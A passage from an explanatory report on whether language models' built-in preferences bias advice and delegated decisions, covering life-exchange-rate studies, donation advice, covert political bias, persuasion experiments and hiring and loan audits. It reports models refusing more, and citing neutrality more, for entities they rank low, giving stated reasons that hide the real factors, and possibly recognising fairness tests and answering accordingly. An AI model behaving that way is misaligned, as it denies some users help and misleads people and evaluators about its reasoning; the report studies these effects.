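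Mazeika added that his team had tried describing the people as ones "who would otherwise die", to rule out assumptions about each country's healthcare quality. He said this changed the rates very little. That phrase makes it clear that the people in the chosen option would die without the rescue, but not that the people in the other option will die. The two rewordings therefore test different things, and both results can be correct.

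The religion results suggest that news value is only part of the explanation. A terminal illness doesn't seem more surprising in a Christian than in an atheist, yet the gap between them was about as large as the gap between Americans and Japanese, and shrank even more. Perhaps the longer wording made GPT-4o's choices depend more on the numbers. That would raise a and, if the difference in b stayed the same, move the exchange rate towards 1 even though the preference for one group was just as strong. A real weakening of the preference could produce the same change in the critic's rates. Someone with the fitted curves could check by comparing their slopes under the two wordings.

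The critic also questioned the fit because it sometimes gave $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000, although a model asked to choose between the two would almost certainly take the larger sum. Mazeika said that some swaps between nearby amounts were normal with noisy data, and that most disappeared when his team asked about every pair. Such random swaps make individual rates less precise, but they wouldn't by themselves produce a consistent ranking of countries.

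### Reasoning and neutral answers

In the same exchange, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. He compared this to the difference between a person's snap judgement and their considered one, and agreed with the critic that the models don't have a single utility function. The original prompt allowed only "A" or "B", so the large rates come from answers given without written reasoning. They may not apply to a model that works through a case before recommending who should get a kidney.

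But "much closer to 1" could still be far enough from 1 to matter over thousands of cases. The effect may also vary by model, as it did in the ladder tests of coherence. And an organisation that processes many simple cases may turn reasoning off to save time and money, in which case the snap judgements are the relevant ones.

Reasoning could bring the rates towards 1 in two ways. The model might notice that nationality is irrelevant and compare the numbers, which would also make its decisions fairer. Or it might recognise a test of prejudice and give the approved answer, in which case the result would tell us less about how it behaves when nobody mentions fairness. A tester could distinguish the two by putting the nationalities in ordinary case files and checking whether reasoning still has the same effect.

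In the neutral-option test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o consistently chose "No preference". This raises the same problem, because "No preference" is also the approved answer. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct their answers to suit the format of the question, and that researchers should check the format before treating such answers as evidence of a deep bias.

Every question in their test compared one person with one person. This can show whether the model will declare two lives equal, but it can't give an exchange rate, because the numbers never change. A better test of equal treatment would keep the neutral option and compare, say, ten Americans with twelve Japanese people, then twelve Americans with ten Japanese people. A model that values all lives equally should choose the twelve both times. A model that chose "No preference" both times would be avoiding the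 question or ignoring two deaths. A model that chose the twelve only when they were Japanese would have a real preference that its neutral answers in the one-to-one comparison didn't reveal.

### The 2026 values dashboard

The values dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, shows rankings for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Center has also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions are about support, influence and trust, and none mentions saving a life.

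| Subject | What the model has to choose |
|---|---|
| People | Which person it would work for and support; whose growing influence it would welcome more; whom it trusts more to do the right thing; whom it cares about more |
| Companies | Which company it would work for and support; whose growing influence it would welcome more; which it trusts more to be a force for good |
| Countries | Whose growing influence it would welcome more; which it trusts more to be a force for good |

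The Center describes the results as the models' own preferences rather than facts about the people, companies and countries. But some of the questions involve facts. Whether a politician has taken bribes, for example, affects whether they can be trusted to do the right thing, so a low ranking could reflect a fair reading of their record. The question about whom the model cares about more comes closest to measuring the weight it gives a person, because concern for someone needn't depend on their conduct.

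The country rankings are even less direct evidence of how a model values lives. A person may want a dictatorship to lose influence because they care about the people living under it. A model could likewise rank a country near the bottom and still value its citizens as much as any other country's. The rankings therefore shouldn't count as a replication of the 2025 result on lives.

The ratings can't give exchange rates either. The questions contain no quantities, so a higher rating shows that a person wins more comparisons but not how many other people the model treats them as being worth. As with the fitted utilities, a large gap between two ratings doesn't show that the model cares much about the difference.

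The Center turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so they gave only a brief reason before each choice. If Mazeika is right about the effect of reasoning on exchange rates, the rankings might also change with reasoning turned on. Single match-ups are unreliable because each model answered only once in each order. A model that favours one person 70% of the time regardless of order will choose that person in both orders 49% of the time, split its answers 42% of the time, and choose the other person twice 9% of the time. A striking result between two famous people is therefore weaker evidence than the overall ranking.

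The Center excludes refusals from the scores and offers no neutral option. If a model declines most comparisons involving a controversial politician, that politician's rating depends on the few it answers, which may not be typical. A user who asks the same question might get a refusal, so the ranking could describe a preference the model seldom expresses in conversation.

### From an exchange rate to an allocation

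If a health charity asked a model to divide 1,000 courses of a drug between clinics in two countries, the model's choice could depend on how many patients each clinic had, how ill they were and what the charity's rules were. None of these experiments gave a model that information or any drugs to distribute, so the 2025 results don't show that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese patient. The rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 when the question included both groups' fates, and the 2.47-fold range that Trhlik and colleagues found across contexts suggests it would also change with the task. Training can also even out the rates, so a figure for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

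The direction of the preference is more useful, because GPT-4o ranked the groups in the same order under both wordings. That is a good reason to check whether it favours the same groups in the charity's own task. The check matters most when the clinics have nearly equal claims, because even a small preference can then decide the outcome. GPT-4o's choices between equal numbers of patients are a better guide to those cases than the exchange rate, which also depends on how its choices change with the number of patients.

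For the charity, a weak response to numbers could lead to more deaths than the national bias. With a slope of 0.3 and variances of 0.5, the formula predicts that a model would choose to save 50 people over 100 about 42% of the time, even when they all come from the same country. A real model would probably choose the 100 nearly every time if the two numbers appeared side by side. But the choice becomes harder when the options also differ in country, illness and cost. Ajayi and colleagues found a similar contrast between direct and indirect comparisons with their ladders. A charity that tested only for national bias could miss this problem.

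GPT-4o's preference for its own wellbeing is less relevant to the decision about the drugs, because no AI system would receive them. It would matter more if the charity asked GPT-4o whether to replace it with a cheaper model and spend the savings on patients.

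## Whether preferences shape advice and whether people follow it

When a model only gives advice, its preferences can change a decision only if they affect the advice and the advice affects what the person does.

The open questions that Mazeika and colleagues asked in 2025, including one about a museum fire, came close to testing the first step, whether preferences shape advice. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. This figure may understate how well utilities predict free answers, because it counts naming a close second as a failure. If a model picks its favourite painting over the closest rival only 55% of the time, it is unlikely to name the favourite in much more than 55% of its answers. But the questions asked what the model itself would do, so there was no user with goals of their own. A model that would save a Titian from the fire might still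 recommend the furniture collection to a visitor who loves furniture.

### Donation advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, added a user to the question. They tested five leading models from two companies, without naming them, on 72 entities to which someone might give money. They don't disclose what kind of entities these were.

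To measure preferences, the researchers had each model choose between the two entities in every one of the 2,556 possible pairs. They repeated each pair five times, alternating the order, and turned the choices into chess-style ratings. They also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. As a check, the researchers had the models sort the same names alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was almost unrelated to the preference rankings, so the models weren't just falling back on a habitual order.

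In separate queries, a user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to give it to. In another version, the user had $100,000 to split among 36 entities. The researchers later tested whether the same rankings predicted refusals and the quality of the models' work. The table gives the rank correlations, where a positive number means that a model favored the entities it ranked higher, by recommending them more, refusing less or answering more accurately.

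| Model | Which entity to give to | How to split the money | Refusals to advise | Accuracy on reading questions | Refusals on reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.15 | none refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | none refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The donation advice followed the rankings almost exactly. However, the "preference" question asked which entity "has the most positive impact on the world". Someone who thinks one hospital does more good than another will normally recommend it to a friend with money to give, and the friend will normally welcome the advice. The request to split the money was even more similar to the ranking question, because it told the model to give more to "more useful" entities. The correlations therefore show that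 a model's judgements carry over from one conversation to another, but not that a preference unrelated to the donor's interests influenced the advice.

To tell these apart, a tester could give the donor a goal. If the donor wants to support music lessons in their own town and the model still recommends its overall favourite, the ranking has overridden the donor's wishes. If the model switches to a local music school, the ranking is only a default for people who don't say what they want. A default can still matter, because thousands of donors who ask the same short question will get the same answer, and if the model misjudges an entity, that error will misdirect all their donations.

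The wording may also have strengthened the link. The models often refused to choose, so Slama and colleagues had the user add "I understand that this is a subjective decision" and ask for a reasonable answer anyway. They acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. They also instructed some models to open with a statement of compliance and wrote that opening themselves for the others, which few ordinary users would do.

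The researchers kept reasoning to a minimum and asked only for a name. A model that could reason more and give a longer answer might have asked what the donor cared about or compared the entities' results. Mazeika said that reasoning brought GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives much closer to 1, and it might also weaken the link between preferences and advice. The results apply best to people who want a quick pick and say little about themselves.

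### Refusals and effort

Slama and colleagues studied refusals by dropping the statement of compliance and repeating each donation question until the model gave a valid answer, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the choice involved entities they ranked low. When both entities ranked low, refusals rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. Model D refused 1.3 million times, and in 37% of cases it gave no valid answer in 100 attempts.

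The models' reasons for refusing also changed with the ranking. When the question involved the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, Models C, D and E cited neutrality in 27–30% of their refusals. For the highest-ranked quarter, they cited it in only 1–2% and almost always called the choice personal. A user who is refused on grounds of neutrality can't tell that the model cites neutrality more often for some entities than for others.

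Controversy could explain part of this pattern. Developers train models to stay out of disputes, and a controversial organisation may both rank low and trigger that training. In that case, the low ranking wouldn't cause the refusals. The researchers say their correlations don't establish causes. Either way, people who ask about some entities get less help than people who ask about others.

A preference could also affect how hard a model works. To test this, the researchers gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user said a correct answer would win $1,000, which the user would donate to a named entity. Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they ranked higher, and Models A and E showed no clear relationship. Model D tended to be less accurate for entities it ranked higher, but this result met the researchers' significance threshold only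 in the smaller of two sets of questions.

Even in Model C, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation of 0.64 measures how well two orders match, so it can be high even when the differences are tiny. Model D refused more often when the money would go to entities it ranked highly, which favouritism would not produce. This is also a reason for caution about the other models' results, because some names in a prompt may make a model more or less careful regardless of its preferences.

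On longer tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between each model's five highest-ranked entities and its five lowest. The models used web search and other tools to work on 53 general research problems and 16 hacking exercises, again with a donation at stake. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect. If a model solves 80% of the tasks and each run is independent, the difference would have to reach about 5.5 percentage points to be significant over 800 runs of the hacking exercises, and about 3 points over 2,650 runs of the research problems. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large drop in effort, but it couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one on the reading questions.

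The link between preferences and behaviour is strongest where the answer is a judgement, and close to zero where the answer is right or wrong. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferences didn't predict performance on writing tasks fits this pattern. An office has less reason to worry about a model's preferences when it uses the model to extract dates from files than when it asks the model which file deserves funding.

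### Bias that users can't see in one answer

When a model recommends a charity by name, the donor can see the recommendation and disagree. *Covert political bias*, in which a model treats matched left-wing and right-wing topics unequally without stating an opinion, is harder to notice because someone who reads only one of the answers has nothing to compare it with.

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, measured this bias with 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They made the same requests about both topics in each pair, such as to argue that the topic is good or to give evidence that it is bad. They used five wordings and four verdicts (good, bad, right and wrong) for each pair, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model. In one example, GPT-5.5 criticised Christianity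 under ten headings. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered a shorter list of harms and attributed many of them to extremists or to particular governments.

The researchers used an LLM as a judge to turn the answers into two scores:

- For *sentiment consistency*, the judge reads both answers in a pair and decides whether their framing shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It works from a list of 38 techniques, such as hedging one side's facts more heavily or calling one side's source "respected" and the other's "partisan".
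- For *helpfulness consistency*, the judge reads each answer separately and rates it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

Both scores are averages, and 100% is the best possible. The table shows the scores with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The last column comes from a public test by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Phan and colleagues also ran this test, which measures how often a model either helps with both of two opposing requests or declines both.

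| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

None of the seven models reached 50% for sentiment consistency, so the judge found at least slight bias in many pairs from every model. These scores are better evidence of covert bias than the helpfulness consistency scores, which, despite their name, measure average helpfulness and don't compare the two sides. If the three ratings count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that helps fully with every left-wing topic and refuses every right-wing one scores 50%, the same as a model that gives everyone partial help. Claude Opus 4.7 has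 the lowest helpfulness score in the table but treated opposing requests alike 90% of the time on Anthropic's test, which suggests that it was often unhelpful to both sides.

The scores also depend on the judge. The researchers repeated the scoring with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges, leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast. They report that the ranking of models held up. Every judge ranked the researchers' own specially trained model first, but the order of the commercial models changed. Among those, GPT-5.5 had the best average of the two scores only when it was the judge, and its sentiment score fell from 38.0% to 26.8% when Gemini did the scoring. A gap of two or three points between models in the table therefore means little. All four judges are also LLMs, and if they share a bias, they could agree that a slanted pair of answers is balanced.

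The prompt's wording also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when asked to argue for a verdict, but 38.9% when asked to "tell me how good" something is. Grok 4.1 Fast's sentiment score ranged from 18.0% to 71.0% across the five wordings. An office that asks for arguments may get much more balanced text than one that asks the same model for descriptions.

The choice of pairs is a more serious problem. The test treats unequal answers as bias, which is fair only if the two topics deserve equal treatment. Gun control and gun rights make a good pair because they are two sides of one dispute. But the list also pairs rugged individualism with systemic racism, which left-wing writers often discuss but don't defend. A model that praises individualism and declines to praise systemic racism would lose points without favouring either side. Pairs of people raise a similar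 problem, because two equally famous politicians may have very different records, and an accurate account of both would then be unequal.

A low score also doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that softens its criticism of the left in half the pairs and of the right in the other half would be inconsistent but have no systematic political bias. To estimate the effect on a decision, a tester would need to know which side benefited in each unequal pair and whether the same side benefited on the topics the office handles.

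### What biased models did to people's choices

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested the second step, whether advice changes people's decisions. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers biased the liberal and conservative ones with hidden instructions. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI but not that it might be biased. They answered a question, exchanged at least three messages with the chatbot, and then answered it again.

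In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than standard marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the right. The regression coefficients were 1.44 and 1.42, so the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot (e^1.44 ≈ 4.2). On topics that conservatives usually support, the liberal chatbot moved both groups to the left.

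The conservative chatbot didn't make Republicans significantly more favourable to conservative topics, perhaps because they already agreed. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved people to the left. That shift might reflect GPT-3.5-turbo's own political lean. But most participants began by asking what the topic was, and people may support a policy more once they know what it does. A comparison group that read an encyclopaedia entry instead would have helped to separate these explanations.

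In the budget task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services. They showed their plan to the chatbot, discussed it and submitted a final version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
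|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

In both groups, about 8.4% of the budget moved between the services that liberals favour and those that conservatives favour. The table compares people's plans with their own earlier ones, so some of the change might also have happened with a neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot, four of the eight changes were significant at the 5% level: education in both groups, veterans' services among Democrats, and public safety among Republicans.

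In the conversations, the chatbots conveyed their bias through what they emphasized. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques that the three chatbots used, such as repetition and appeals to authority. But the conservative chatbot wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. Tests of covert bias are designed to detect this kind of uneven framing. The budget task also gave the chatbots more opportunity to influence participants, because 48% of them asked for the chatbot's opinion on the budget, compared with about 6% in the opinion task.

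About 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Noticing the bias made no significant difference to its effect. This comparison is limited because people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed may have disagreed most with the chatbot, and they might have changed their minds even more if they hadn't noticed. The researchers add that the study may have been too small to detect a benefit from noticing.

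They also report that people who rated their knowledge of AI above average were slightly less affected. Only the result for Democrats on conservative topics was clearly significant, and two results in the budget task were borderline. With so many combinations of party, task and service, a few such results could arise by chance.

The study's main limitation as evidence about models' own preferences is that the researchers introduced the bias themselves. Their neutral chatbot declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass Test's statements, while the biased ones almost always took one. The experiment shows that people can follow a chatbot with a strong, deliberate slant, but a commercial model's own lean is usually weaker. The study also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old.

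### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Evidence about models' own leanings is thinner. Phan and colleagues report that in an experiment by Potter and colleagues (2024) with 935 US voters, short conversations with LLMs reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. Potter and colleagues also found that 18 LLMs favoured Joe Biden over Trump, so the shift matched the models' lean. But some people answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, so the 20% has to be compared with the share who would have shifted without the conversation.

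*DeliberationBench* (2026) covers 4,088 conversations between people and six LLMs about 65 policy questions. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, with no significant overall difference on any of the 12 topics. The models may lean the same way, or their leanings may have hardly mattered and people responded to information any of the models would have given them.

The same study compared the changes in people's views with those from deliberative opinion polls, in which people discuss an issue with others and hear arguments from several sides. This offers a way to tell influence from bias. If a chatbot changes people's views the way such a discussion does, the reason may simply be that they learned more. A change of mind after a conversation is therefore not enough to show that a model's preference did harm.

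Advice had little effect in two studies of financial decisions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose a pension portfolio and received an AI recommendation. People's starting distance from the recommendation was the main predictor of their final distance, with a coefficient of 0.925, so someone who started 40 points further away than another person typically ended 37 points further away. Neither the choice of AI model nor adding a rationale made a significant difference.

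In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People liked the AI's advice better than the human advice, but neither detectably changed how they split the money. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment would miss an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation more than half the time. An effect of that size could still matter to a charity with millions of donors.

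The contrast with the budget task could have several causes. The mayors were spending an imaginary city's money, while the charity experiment involved a real prize. People probably have firmer views about their own money than about municipal budgets. The budget chatbots also had instructions to favour one side. No experiment here varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which protects people.

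*Tailored to you* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships outside the laboratory after 20-minute conversations. Those are self-reports, and someone who had already decided to see a doctor may credit the chatbot. The same paper cites Landes and colleagues (2026), who found that people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. That reluctance gives little protection against covert bias, because a selective choice of good reasons is harder to spot than poor reasoning.

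### What warnings do

Orchinik and Rand (September 2026) reported the most direct test of whether a warning helps in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with an LLM instructed to change their minds on a political question. Some first read a short notice that LLMs can be set up to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their views by 48% on average (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, telling people which way the model would argue added no significant protection.

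The size of the benefit is less certain than the interval suggests. People without a warning shifted by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced that shift by about 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The researchers averaged the percentages and the points separately, and the two averages can weight the topics differently. The warnings clearly helped, but "about half" may overstate the benefit where the model was most persuasive.

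This is compatible with Fisher's finding about people who detected bias by themselves. The notice came before the conversation, when people could still decide how to read the answers, and the researchers assigned it at random to much larger groups. By the time someone detects a slant unaided, the argument may already have influenced them.

A warning can also make people reject good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue against beliefs that most academic economists consider mistaken, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and told it to persuade people while staying truthful. Some of the 2,144 participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. This message reduced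 persuasion by 28% compared with no message. Only 22.1% of people who saw it gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no message.

People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more, although DiGiuseppe and Robison had expected that they might stop engaging with a source they distrusted. Arguing more would be useful in a reviewer who was objecting to errors, but these people were resisting a position that most experts hold. Their trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly, whereas Orchinik and Rand's more general notice had no significant effect on trust.

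### When a human reviewer removes the bias

A simple formula shows why human review can leave some of a bias in place. Suppose a reviewer combines their own judgement with the model's advice:

decision = (1 − w) × own judgement + w × advice

The weight a reviewer gives the advice is w, which ranges from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). If the model's scores for one group are 2 points too low and w is 0.4, the decisions for that group will be 0.8 points too low. Differences between reviewers tend to average out over many cases, but this error remains. A warning that halves w reduces the error to 0.4 points, but it also halves the influence of whatever the model got right. If the office knows the size and direction of the bias, the reviewer can add the 2 points back and keep the rest of the advice.

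Review can therefore remove a bias when the reviewer has a good independent basis for the decision and little need of the advice, which may be true of people with settled views about their own money. It can also do so when the reviewer can check the advice against the original evidence or a fixed rule. A caseworker who reads the interview transcript can notice that a summary left out a threat against the claimant. If the caseworker reads only the summary, w is effectively 1 for that fact, whatever the official policy on who decides. DOGE's staff were in the same position when they judged grants without reading the applications.

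Writing down an answer in advance does not by itself prevent a chatbot from influencing the decision. Participants in the budget task submitted their own plan before they saw any advice, and the chatbots still influenced them. A reviewer also cannot easily detect a bias that appears only in a comparison. An official who asks for the arguments against one housing policy will see a reasonable memo. Someone would have to request the same memo about the rival policy to discover that it is twice as harsh.

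Reviewers may check a model's output least when its bias matches their own views. *Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Messer (2025) in which people relied more on AI-generated content when its bias seemed to match their own politics. If so, an office whose staff mostly share the model's bias would correct little of it, even with many reviewers. Reviewers with different views would help more if they saw the same cases and had time to compare their decisions.

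Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers who made one or two decisions. A caseworker handles the same kind of file every day, which could make them better at spotting errors or more inclined to accept whatever the model suggests. An office can find out which by comparing reviewers with and without the model's advice on the same files.

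## How preferences change decisions left to the model

When an organisation delegates a decision to a model, people write the criteria, but nobody reviews the model's output in individual cases before it takes effect. A typical system puts an applicant's file into a prompt along with the criteria. The model replies with a label, such as "reject", or with a score, which the software compares with a cutoff that people chose. The applicant then gets an acceptance or a rejection.

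### A small bias at a cutoff

Suppose two equally large groups of applicants are equally good, and the scores in each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the top 10% pass, the cutoff is 1.28. Now suppose the model adds 0.2 to every score in group A. Members of that group pass if their unbiased score is above 1.08, so their pass rate is:

1 − Φ(1.28 − 0.2) = 1 − Φ(1.08) ≈ 0.14

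Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, 140 from group A and 100 from group B are accepted, so A gets 40% more acceptances. On a test marked out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 points, the bias would be only 2 points per applicant.

This calculation keeps the cutoff fixed, so the total number of acceptances rises. If the number of places is fixed instead, the cutoff has to rise to about 1.39, and 11.7% of A and 8.3% of B pass. The ratio is still about 1.4, but 17 people in every 1,000 from B lose a place they would otherwise have had.

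The same bias matters more when selection is stricter:

| Pass rate without bias | Pass rate with a bias of 0.2 | Increase in acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 40% |
| 1% | 1.67% | 67% |

Random noise, unlike a bias, leaves the groups' pass rates equal if it is equally large in both groups, but it changes which individuals pass. The organisation turns away some good applicants and accepts weaker ones.

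Averaging the scores of several models reduces noise. If each model's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of a four-model average has a standard deviation of 0.25. But if all four models add 0.2 to group A's scores, the average also adds 0.2. If three add 0.2 and the fourth subtracts 0.2, the average adds 0.1, and A's pass rate is about 12%. Averaging therefore reduces bias only when the models' biases differ in direction, but Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities.

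### Factors that the model doesn't mention

To find a bias like this, a tester can change one fact in a file and see whether the decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test for hiring, loans and university admissions. They tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An LLM read 30 sample files for each task and suggested attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It then wrote two versions of each file, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Each tested model wrote out its reasoning for each version and accepted or rejected the applicant.

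If an attribute has no effect, the decisions that differ between versions should favour each version about equally often. Arcuschin and colleagues reported a bias when the imbalance was statistically significant and the model gave the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the decisions that differed. The table shows the size of these unstated biases as differences in acceptance rate, in percentage points.

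| Task | Files | Towards women | Towards racial, ethnic or religious minorities | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 2.8–5.1 (five models) | 2.7–5.1 (five models) | Spanish: 4.0 (one model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 1.5–2.8 (five models) | 2.0–6.0 (two models) | Good English: 2.1–4.8 (three models); formal tone: 3.3–4.4 (two models) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 2.6–6.0 (three models) | 2.6–5.8 (four models) | – |

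None of the gender effects favoured men, and none of the effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the majority.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected the first, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the second on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. Neither the rejected applicant nor an appeals officer who saw only that file would have reason to suspect that religion mattered.

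Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned such attributes much more often. It brought up one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour and sometimes called it irrelevant. Because the test excludes attributes that a model often cites, Grok's short list of unstated biases doesn't show that its decisions were fairer.

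The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The rewritten files may differ in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42% of the suggested attributes for this reason. Arcuschin and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because their strict statistical tests discard borderline effects. But such tests mainly reduce the number of effects found, and those that pass tend to look larger than they are. For about a third of the reported biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

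The method works on known cases. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to follow a hidden bias, the test detected it 85% of the time and always got the direction right. But the test can't determine whether a factor is legitimate. For example, a lender might defend a preference for fluent English but not a preference for a particular religion.

The reasons a model gives for its choice can also be false. When *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models two equally qualified candidates, some acknowledged the tie but then chose one for "better formatting", even though the résumés were formatted similarly. When the models had to choose, they picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than white ones.

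### Tests that change only the name

A simpler test uses two identical applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had 14 models each judge 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. Each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models answered in one word whether to offer a phone interview.

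GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results lose significance after a correction for the number of models. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

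Gao and colleagues suggest that later training reversed the bias, which is plausible, but they didn't test it, and GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from 2023. An and colleagues (2025), in an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, also found that leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An audit that reports race and gender gaps separately could miss this, because an advantage for Black women can hide a penalty for Black men.

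The newest audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no racial or gender bias. In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applications, credit files and emergency patients by rating them, giving a yes-or-no decision or ranking four at a time. The names were the only cue to race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the callback rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

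This null result is stronger for some tasks than for others. In the ratings, Black applicants had an advantage of 0.04 standard deviations over white applicants, with an interval from 0 to 0.07. A bias of 0.07 would raise a 10% pass rate to about 11.3%, so the data are consistent with only a modest effect. But the study's least sensitive comparisons could detect only effects of at least 0.22 standard deviations. The bias in the worked example, which gave one group 40% more acceptances, would be slightly too small for them to detect.

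Vohra and Ravikiran also show that testing models with identical profiles under different names can mislead. The models ranked one profile under four names equally every time, but they did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show any special care about race. The models usually identified a test of fairness when asked what the request was for. When the profiles also differed in quality, they volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time, so the ranking results come from those tests.

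The order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings at least as much as any demographic trait did. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places. This effect is noise if the order is random, but many offices keep files in alphabetical order, which would systematically favor people whose names come early in the alphabet.

The three sets of results may be compatible. Arcuschin and colleagues changed pronouns, affiliations and whole sentences, which signal a group more clearly than a name does, and they let the models reason. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged over five newer models, which could hide a small gap in one of them. Both name audits included Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black names by 1.04 points on Gao's larger sample. An employer can't tell from the pooled null result whether its own model has a gap of that size.

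### Nationality and party

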